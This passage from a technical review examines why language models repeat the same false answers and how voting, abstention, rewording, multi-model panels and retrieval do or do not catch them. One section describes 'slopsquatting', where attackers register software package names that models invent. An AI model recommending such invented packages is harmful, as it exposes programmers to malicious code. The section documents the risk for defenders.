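| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most of the questions, but average accuracy rose because the gains on the rest were larger than the losses. For example, a model might be right 20% of the time on six questions and 50% of the time on four others. If voting reduces the six to 0% and raises the four to 100%, accuracy falls on 60% of the questions, but average accuracy rises from 32% to 40%.

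GPQA's four-option format makes large gains from voting more likely than large losses. With enough samples, a wrong answer can win the vote only if the right one has less than half the probability, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. The right answer can win with slightly more than a quarter of the probability, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest loss and gain in the table are close to these limits.

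The 56.6% and 65.7% figures are less alarming than they sound, partly because they include tiny losses, such as a fall from 1% to 0%. They also follow almost automatically from how rarely these models' votes were right. If a vote is right on 37% of questions, the modal answer is wrong on about 63%, and voting lowers accuracy on all of those except the ones the model never gets right. If a model's votes were right 90% of the time, voting could lower accuracy on only about 10% of questions. Llama-3-8B is also a weak test case, since random guessing would score 25%.

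The level of agreement among samples did not show which votes were harmful. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right on 52.5% of questions. For Llama, it was right on 28.6%, slightly below the 30.4% on questions where fewer than half of its samples agreed, though the high-agreement group had only 35 questions. Bahuguna also tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64 samples. The rule used 29% to 37% fewer samples than always voting over 64, with almost identical accuracy.

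The model's confidence in the option letter it wrote didn't help either. In a separate run with Qwen, the odds of the written letter over the next most likely one were typically hundreds of millions to one, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes the letter. The letter's probability then reflects what the reasoning concluded, but gives almost no information about whether the reasoning was sound.

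### Errors that a rewording can correct

A model may repeat a false answer to one wording of a question and answer another wording correctly. Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions in 30 wordings, with several instructions and five decoding settings. They sorted the questions a model got wrong under the original prompt into three groups.

- If at least one variation produced the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question in psychology, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which many people answer with "two" although they know that it was Noah.
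- If every variation produced a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation".
- If no variation produced the right answer but the model said at least once that it was unsure, the response is "expressed uncertainty", which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination.

When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. The researchers then ran 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. The seven methods that rely on measures of uncertainty missed about a third of the errors in both groups. They corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the flagged confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

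A vote over rewordings would usually fail to fix a semantic illusion, because in the median case the right answer appeared in only 17% of the rewordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama. At 17%, about five of the 30 wordings give the right answer, so it wins outright only if no wrong answer appears more than four times. The other 25 wordings would then have to give at least seven different wrong answers. That could happen when the question asks for an obscure date, but not when it has one popular wrong answer.

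A single success also does not prove that the model knew the answer. A model that guesses correctly 3% of the time has about a 60% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts (1 − 0.97³⁰), and one success is enough to classify the error as a semantic illusion. Testing more wordings can only move errors out of the confabulation group, so the size of each group depends partly on how many wordings the researchers test.

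### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample. Kim and colleagues would call Farquhar's sotorasib example a semantic illusion, because some of the samples name the right protein variant.

| What the model does | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer in some samples and a wrong one in others | confabulation | semantic illusion |
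| Gives different wrong answers, never the right one | confabulation | confabulation |
| Gives the same wrong answer under every wording | not a confabulation | confabulation |
| Repeats a wrong answer under one wording, but is right under another | not a confabulation | semantic illusion |

Both meanings of "confabulation" are in current use. The 2026 paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for example, uses the word for answers that are arbitrary or contradict each other across samples. A reader who learns that semantic entropy detects confabulations well, and that uncertainty-based methods rarely correct them, could easily assume that both findings concern the same errors.

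Neither meaning matches what Tan and colleagues call consistent errors. Their test uses only one wording of each question, so it would include errors from both of the last two rows.

### Software packages that don't exist

Invented software packages are a well-studied case of repeated falsehoods. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name. Anyone can publish a package under an unused name on PyPI or npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript. If a model tells programmers to install a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting".

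In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model invents the same package name when a prompt is repeated. They took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A vote over the ten runs would discard the names that never came back but keep those that always did. The test probably over-represents recurring names, because a name the model gives often is more likely to appear in the first place.

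Greedy decoding doesn't remove the problem either. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models on Python tasks. With ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the packages the models named did not exist, compared with 19.3% with greedy decoding.

Models from different companies sometimes invent the same package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming prompts each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names in total, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104, less than 5% of the names, account for 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Each prompt ran only once per model, so these figures measure repetition across prompts and models, not across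 repeated samples of the same prompt.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that newer models mostly invent one-off names, and that no single invented package appears in all of them. But it found only 47 invented Python modules, which may be too few to reveal a small group of common ones. Most invented names can be rare even if a few common ones account for a large share of the mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues also found that 81% of invented names came from only one model.

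### What causes consistent errors

Tan and colleagues did not test what causes consistent errors, but they suggest that the causes may be common misconceptions in the training text or biases that a model acquires in later training. Outdated facts and missing knowledge are also plausible causes. The evidence differs for each of the four.

A model trained to predict text tends to repeat the claims in it. If a falsehood appears more often than the truth in answer to some question, it can become the model's most common answer, as on Question B. Accurate text can also lead to errors. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes hallucinations that arise when a model repeats a statement outside the setting in which it was true. Researchers disagree about whether such errors count as hallucinations. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) does not count a claim as a hallucination if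 any part of the training data supports it.

The shared package names are indirect evidence for this explanation, because companies train their models on similar public text. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, which the models then learn. But models may also produce the same wrong name by extending a naming convention too far. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names such as "@ember/service", which look like installable packages but come only as part of the main one. Churilov tested neither explanation. Counting how often a falsehood appears in the training text would give stronger evidence, as would training two models on text that differs only in whether it includes the falsehood, but none of these studies did either.

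Outdated facts are the consistent errors with the clearest cause, since a fixed model cannot learn about changes after its training ended. If all its training text names the same prime minister, it will probably keep naming that person after someone else takes office. It is less clear how many consistent errors arise this way. The answers to science and trivia questions rarely change, so outdated facts probably explain few of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted. Churilov found that the models still suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had once removed as malware. The models may have learned those names from old text. But attackers choose names that people are likely to type, so the models may instead have generated the same names independently.

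A model that lacks a fact can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly if the question suggests one. Missing knowledge probably causes scattered errors more often, because a model that doesn't know a date can guess many different ones. But when several models were missing the package name for the command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they made the same guess. The correct name is "huggingface_hub[cli]", but they gave "huggingface-cli", an obvious guess because "CLI" is a common abbreviation for such a tool. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This helps to explain why a model answers when it lacks the facts, but not why it would guess the same way every time.

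Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that missing knowledge matters. When they told the models they could say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of errors to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. This suggests that the models could partly detect that they lacked the answer. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a single unsure reply among all the variations is enough to move an error from confabulation to expressed uncertainty.

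Missing knowledge can't be the only cause. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they know the right one. To check whether these cases were random noise, the researchers compared them across two prompt settings. The questions that produced confident errors in one setting overlapped with those in the other more than random selections of the same size did.

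Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, can make an existing error more consistent. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many chat models are overconfident even when the original text predictor was well calibrated. Rewarding majority answers has the same effect by design. If such training raises the share of the wrong leading answer on Question B from 60% to 95%, the model's answers look less scattered and the mistake would often pass Tan and colleagues' test.

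Further training may also strengthen answers that belong to other questions. The thesis on learning dynamics tracked a model's confidence in an answer that was right for a different question in the training set. That confidence rose throughout training, and the effect was stronger when the two questions were similar. By the same process, a model that learns the opening date of one bridge might become more confident in that date when asked about another bridge. The evidence that post-training can sharpen answers is therefore fairly good. But none of these studies counted consistent errors in the same model before and after post-training, so they don't show how many such errors it causes.

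### Why a repeated falsehood misleads more

Asking again to check an answer exposes an error only if the second answer is different. That happens 90% of the time after a wrong year on Question A, but only 40% of the time after the popular wrong answer to Question B. If the error is fully consistent, it never happens.

Repetition can also give a user unjustified confidence. Suppose a user thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right, and believes the model would repeat a right answer 90% of the time but a wrong one only 10%. Seeing the same answer again multiplies the odds that it is right by nine, which raises the user's confidence to 95%. But if the model repeats wrong answers 90% of the time too, the second answer is no evidence, and the chance that it is right is still 70%. Variation between the answers would have given the user a reason for doubt, even if each answer sounded confident.

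Comparing answers doesn't help people catch an error when they have all received the same false answer. If a model's wrong answers to a question vary, ten colleagues who ask it will probably get conflicting replies and look the fact up. If the model gives them all the same wrong answer, their replies will match, and another company's model that shares the error will seem to confirm it.

A predictable mistake is also easier to exploit. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noticed that they kept suggesting "huggingface-cli". Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so we don't know how many people followed a model's advice. A package named after something a model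 had invented only once would probably get far fewer downloads.

Such registrations still seem to be rare. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. Predictability also helps defenders, because a registry can block names that models repeatedly hallucinate. When Churilov reported an earlier list of shared names, PyPI's security team replied that its existing rules allowed 41 of them to be registered.

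## Abstaining, rewording and asking other models

A vote can't remove an error that most of the samples share, so developers often add another step. The program can decline to answer when too few samples agree, ask the question in several wordings, or ask several models.

### Declining to answer

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tested an abstention rule as a baseline for their own method of reducing hallucinations.

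1. The model answers the question once at temperature 0.
2. It answers the same question *k* more times at temperature 1.
3. It compares each of these samples with the first answer and decides whether both name the same person, place or thing. Its instructions are to ignore whether either answer is true.
4. If at least half of the *k* samples match the first answer, the program returns that answer. Otherwise it abstains.

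The samples only approve or block the first answer, so they can never replace it with a better one.

These are the results on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions. The last column, coverage, is the share of questions the program answered.

| Model | Wrong, no rule | Wrong, with rule | Right, no rule | Right, with rule | Coverage with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0 | 11.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 85.3 |
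| Gemma-3-12B | 23.1 | 13.7 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8 | 2.1 | 79.9 | 58.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 | 6.9 | 67.1 | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5 | 1.7 | 55.5 | 14.8 | 16.5 |

With Gemma-2-9B, the rule halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by only 3 percentage points. Of the answers the program still gave, 87% were right, up from 78%. Qwen2.5-3B made very few errors under the rule, but it answered only one question in six. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often couldn't reliably judge whether two answers matched, so some of these abstentions may come from failed comparisons rather than real disagreement.

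Whether an answer passes depends on the probability the model assigns to it, not on whether it is true. The table shows the chance of passing with ten samples, under this rule and under a stricter one.

| First answer | Its probability | At least 5 of 10 match | At least 8 of 10 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scattered error | 20% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Question A, right answer | 40% | 37% | 1% |
| Question B, popular wrong answer | 60% | 83% | 17% |
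| A consistent error | 95% | almost 100% | 99% |

Scattered errors rarely pass because few samples repeat them, but a consistent error passes as easily as a well-known fact. On the two test questions, the rule blocks the right answer 63% of the time and lets the wrong one through 83% of the time. The stricter rule stops most of the wrong answers to Question B, but it also blocks nearly all the right answers to Question A and still lets the consistent error through.

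Requiring half of the samples to agree loses the advantage of voting on Question A, where the right year can win without a majority. Requiring a clear lead over the runner-up instead wouldn't separate the two questions either, because the leading answer is 30 points ahead on both.

The rule also helped less on FreshQA, a benchmark whose answers are updated as the world changes. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 50.0% to 54.8%. Outdated facts are a likely reason.

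The researchers' own method, VeriFY, trains the model to check its own answers. The model answers, writes a check question, answers that, answers the original question again, and abstains if its first and last answers conflict. Llama-3.1-8B answered 75.8% of questions correctly with VeriFY and 58.4% with the sampling rule, but it also gave more wrong answers with VeriFY (9.7% against 2.1%). The researchers discarded training examples in which a wrong answer passed the check, so VeriFY models were never trained on consistent errors.

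### Spotting an error and correcting it

Abstaining can't increase the number of right answers, because it only withholds answers. To gain right answers, a program has to replace wrong ones, and Sethi gives a formula for when that pays. A "gate" is a rule that decides when to replace an answer, for example when agreement is below 50%. The change in accuracy is

Δ = Pr(gate fires) × [er − (1 − e)h]

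where

- Pr(gate fires) is the share of questions on which the program replaces its first answer
- *e* is the share of those first answers that were wrong
- *r* is the chance that the replacement is right when the first answer was wrong
- *h* is the chance that the replacement is wrong when the first answer was right.

Suppose the gate fires on 20% of questions, with e = 0.6, r = 0.25 and h = 0.2. Out of 1,000 questions, the program replaces 200 answers. Of these, 120 were wrong, and the replacement corrects 30 of them. The other 80 were right, and the replacement spoils 16. The net gain is 14 right answers, or 1.4 percentage points:

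0.2 × (0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014

If *r* were below about 0.13, the same gate would lower accuracy, even though most of the answers it flagged were wrong. Each replacement also uses resources. If a right answer is worth 1, replacing is worthwhile only when the term in brackets, here 0.07, is larger than the value of those resources.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high *r*. A perfect detector flags only errors, so e = 1 and Δ = Pr(gate fires) × r. If every replacement is also wrong, r = 0 and the gain is zero. When the replacement is one fresh sample, *r* is the model's chance of being right on that question, which is 40% on Question A, 30% on Question B and close to zero for a consistent error. Kim and colleagues' correction rates show how much *r* can vary. The rates were about 30% for errors that some rewording fixed and 4% for errors that no rewording fixed.

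Sethi found that agreement across reworded prompts predicted a model's success almost perfectly, but using it to correct the model's choices did not win more games. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, played a text game in which it moved through a house and handled objects. At each step, the program compared the model's greedy choice with its choices under three rewordings of the prompt. If fewer than half matched, it replaced the choice with a random sample. Agreement predicted which games the model would win with an AUROC of 0.990. However, the model won the same 11 of 30 games with this check as without it, and the check required 4.6 times as many calls.

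This is weak evidence about gates in general. Only 26 of the 30 games were distinct, which is too few to rule out a true effect of up to about 11 points. The records also don't show how often the gate fired. It may have replaced bad choices with other bad choices, or hardly replaced any.

A larger test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows why the firing rate matters. On 60 grade-school maths problems, the gates replaced no answers, so Δ had to be zero. The test was also too small to show a significant gain. The model made only four errors, and a standard significance test required at least six corrections with no correct answers made wrong. Correcting all four errors would have given p = 0.125. Sethi would have needed 157 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points.

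In the separate check, random samples disagreed with only two of the 60 greedy answers, both of which were wrong. A fresh sample corrected one of them, so Δ = (2/60) × 0.5, or 1.7 points. The samples agreed with the other two wrong answers, so no threshold on agreement could have caught them.

To be worth using, a gate should also beat a plain vote, which needs no confidence score. When DeepSeek played the house game, its success rate rose from 86.7% with greedy decoding to 93.3% with a vote that stopped early once the samples agreed. Between them, the voting methods succeeded in five games that greedy decoding failed, while the gates succeeded in three of those five and no others.

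### Asking in other words

Rewording the question can expose errors that depend on its wording. One VeriFY training example asks who was President when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model answered Eisenhower, but when asked which US leader held office in the year the comic strip first appeared, it answered Truman, who was President when the strip began in 1950. This single rewording exposed the error but left a tie between two answers, and the example trains the model to abstain even though its second answer was correct.

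A program can take a vote across wordings by writing several paraphrases of the question, collecting answers to each and returning the most common answer overall. This finds the answer with the highest average probability across the wordings, whereas an ordinary vote finds the most probable answer under one wording.

Suppose that, as before, the model gives the right answer to Question B 30% of the time and the popular wrong answer 60% of the time under the original wording. Under each of two rewordings, it gives the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 25%. Averaged over the three wordings, the right answer has a probability of 50% and the wrong one about 37%, so a vote over many samples returns the right answer. If the rewordings leave the probabilities at 30% and 60%, the vote returns the wrong answer. If only the original wording worked, voting across wordings replaces a right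 answer with a wrong one.

Answers often change when a question is reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, averaged over the models it tested, 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions got at least two different answers across paraphrases.

Combining answers across wordings can make a model much more consistent without making it more accurate. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, collected a model's answers to four paraphrases of each TruthfulQA question. They then asked the question again in different wordings, each time showing the model its earlier answers and telling it to choose the one that seemed most correct. The table shows how often the answers entailed one another and how many words they shared with a reference answer, a rough measure of accuracy.

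| Model | Consistency before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 35.5 | 84.4 | 42.1 | 41.0 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 26.5 | 66.3 | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 24.9 | 10.3 | 40.1 | 44.2 |

For OpenAI's text-davinci-003, consistency more than doubled while accuracy barely changed. Some of that increase was almost guaranteed because the model chose from the same short list each time. StableVicuna became less consistent but somewhat more accurate. The method relies on the model's choice instead of counting votes. All these models are now old.

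Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more direct test in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They gave 13 models paraphrases of questions from two factual and two maths benchmarks. To keep the meaning fixed, they accepted a paraphrase only if a language model judged it equivalent to the original and an entailment classifier found that each entailed the other. Human annotators agreed with these checks 92% to 98% of the time. The models used greedy decoding, so differences between answers came from the wording rather than random sampling.

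In the least stable cases for GPT-4.1, 47% of the questions got conflicting results across their wordings. Its average accuracy changed much less, typically by up to 5 points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Vote over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
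| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

On the two maths benchmarks, the vote did better than the average wording in 23 of 26 model-benchmark pairs, but better than the original wording in only three. Models may do well on the original wordings because they saw them in training, or because the paraphrases are slightly less clear. A user's own question has no such advantage, so the average wording is probably the fairer comparison for everyday use.

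The results on the factual benchmarks are harder to interpret because Faghih and colleagues marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then took the most common mark. This treats all wrong answers as the same answer. On Question A, "incorrect" would win with 60%, although a vote on the answers themselves would return the right year. On SimpleQA, taking the most common mark did worse than the average wording for 11 of the 13 models, but a vote on the answers might have done better.

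The researchers also report that a model can improve its accuracy by paraphrasing the question. The right answer often appears for at least one wording, but the program still has to pick it out from the others.

### Giving each attempt a different strategy

Developers can vary the instructions as well as the question. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried this in AIMO 3, a contest in which AI systems solve 50 olympiad-level maths problems. The system ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b eight times per problem at temperature 1 and took a vote that gave confident attempts more weight. In the versions with mixed prompts, some attempts had instructions to try small cases first, work backwards, or identify the type of problem before solving it.

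| Instructions for the eight attempts | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All original | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 original, 1 of each alternative | 40 |
| 3 original, 5 alternative | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| All "small cases first" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "identify the type" | 36 |

The mixtures did not improve the vote. Nitarach concludes that more variety makes it worse, but each mixture has only one score, and identical runs of the original system ranged from 34 to 42. A single run can be misleading. For example, a set of instructions to write code first scored 41 at first, then 38 and 34 in later runs.

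Nitarach's explanation is plausible. A high temperature already makes the attempts differ, so new instructions add little variety, and each new set scored lower on its own than the original instructions. Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with the same number of attempts.

The contest's organisers found that gpt-oss-120b solved an average of about 45.5 problems at least once in 20 attempts. The gap between that and 39.3 comes partly from having more attempts and partly from problems where a more common wrong answer outvotes the right one. One way to identify the right answer in maths is to test each candidate against the conditions of the problem. An isolated fact, such as the year a bridge opened, can usually be checked only against a source.

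### Asking other models

A second model can correct an error that the first one always makes, unless it makes the same error. When the 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the test's 305 questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though that figure includes some lucky guesses because each question had only four options. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

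That conclusion holds only in comparison with the strongest models. The vote did better than 11 of its 15 members and almost 10 points better than the average member, at 74.6%. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would do better using the vote than picking a model at random. But anyone with a set of checked questions can identify the best one, and then the vote adds little.

Weak models would make an equal vote less accurate even if all the models erred independently. When a model that is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions votes with two weaker models of equal accuracy, the majority is right more often than the first model alone only if the other two are each right more than 75% of the time.

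| Accuracy of the two other models | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 70% | 86.8% |
| 75% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 95.2% |

The panel does better than its best member only if the partners are right more than 75% of the time. They have to be right even more often when errors overlap.

### How much a mixed panel can gain

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this overlap using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models answered yes or no in four tasks, such as judging whether evidence supports a claim or whether a program is correct.

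Their analysis assigns each model a hidden score on each question:

√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

where W is a part that all the models share, such as the difficulty of the question, and εᵢ is specific to model *i*. Both are random draws from a standard bell curve. The correlation ρ sets how much of the score is shared. If each model is right with probability *p*, it answers correctly when its score is below Φ⁻¹(p), the point on the bell curve with a share *p* of the draws below it.

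With an unlimited number of models, their individual parts cancel out. The majority is then right whenever √ρ × W is below Φ⁻¹(p), so if *p* is above one half, the majority's error rate is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of draws below x.

Between models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. If each model is right 80% of the time, an unlimited panel with that correlation would still be wrong about 14% of the time. The error rate would be about 6% if ρ were 0.3, and 20%, the same as for a single model, if it were 1. Between repeated samples from the same model, the median ρ was 1.00, and a vote over three of them brought almost no benefit. (This is a correlation across questions, not between samples on a single question.)

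Mixed panels can therefore remove some errors that repeated sampling can't, but their error rate has a floor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that the same floor applies even to the best possible way of combining the answers. Under these simplified assumptions, lowering it takes better or less similar models rather than a cleverer voting rule.

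Turkmen and colleagues also work out which models to choose. If errors were independent, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models. When errors overlap, a slightly weaker model that fails on different questions can improve the panel more than a strong one that repeats the other members' mistakes. In one example from a set of medical questions, three of the four members of a panel drawn from four companies' models answered correctly, while most members of a panel of GPT models got the same question wrong. The first panel had an average accuracy of 72%, and the GPT panel 81%.

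The researchers picked that example to illustrate the idea, but they also tested their method on two sets of questions and a set of film reviews. The method starts with one model and keeps adding whichever model provides the most new information about the right answer. In these tests, it consistently did better than picking the most accurate models. It needs questions with known answers to measure where each model fails.

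Li and Hai also used such measurements to choose how many votes a panel should require. A simple majority is rarely the best threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If approving a faulty program is worse than rejecting a good one, for example, the panel should require more than a simple majority for approval. Choosing the threshold from measured error rates and the severity of each mistake reduced total errors, weighted by severity, by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. Most of that reduction came from accounting for severity, and about a fifth from accounting for the overlap between models.

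Examining the reasoning of a panel's members can also work better than counting their votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program called AgentAuditor lines up the agents' solutions and finds the steps at which they diverge. A judge model compares the competing steps and picks the better-supported one, regardless of how many agents took it. On grade-school maths problems where the majority vote was wrong and a minority was right, the program chose the right answer 65% of the time.

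Across four benchmarks and four kinds of multi-agent system, AgentAuditor was about 3 points more accurate than a vote. An ordinary judge model that read the complete solutions did no better than a vote on average, so comparing solutions at the point where they diverge seems to matter. The researchers also trained their judge on problems with known answers, which a plain vote doesn't need. The method is best suited to questions where the agents show their reasoning. If three agents say that a bridge opened in 1929 and one says 1931, without giving reasons, the judge has little to compare.

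### Looking the answer up

Every panel fails on some questions because no member has the information. On the Colombian law test, one question was about a specific government resolution whose text was not in the prompt, and all 15 models got it wrong. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. The researchers suggest that the ruling came after the models' training data ended. Adding more samples, wordings or models of the same age wouldn't supply the missing text.

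Retrieval can correct errors that a fresh sample would only repeat. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents or the web and puts the relevant passages in the prompt, so the model can read the answer there. In Sethi's formula, this raises *r* for those errors, which fits the higher correction rate that Kim and colleagues found for methods with outside knowledge.

Retrieval introduces its own errors. The Colombian law researchers did not test any model with retrieval, but they cite a US study in which commercial legal research tools that use it gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time. A search can return a wrong or outdated passage, and the model can misread a good one. If a retrieved page contains the popular wrong answer to Question B, the samples will probably shift towards that answer and agree more often.

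Developers also have to decide when to search. Searching only when samples disagree saves time and money, but it misses consistent errors, which most need an outside source. A safer rule is to search for certain types of question, such as those about office-holders, recent rulings or the names of software packages, even if every sample gives the same answer.
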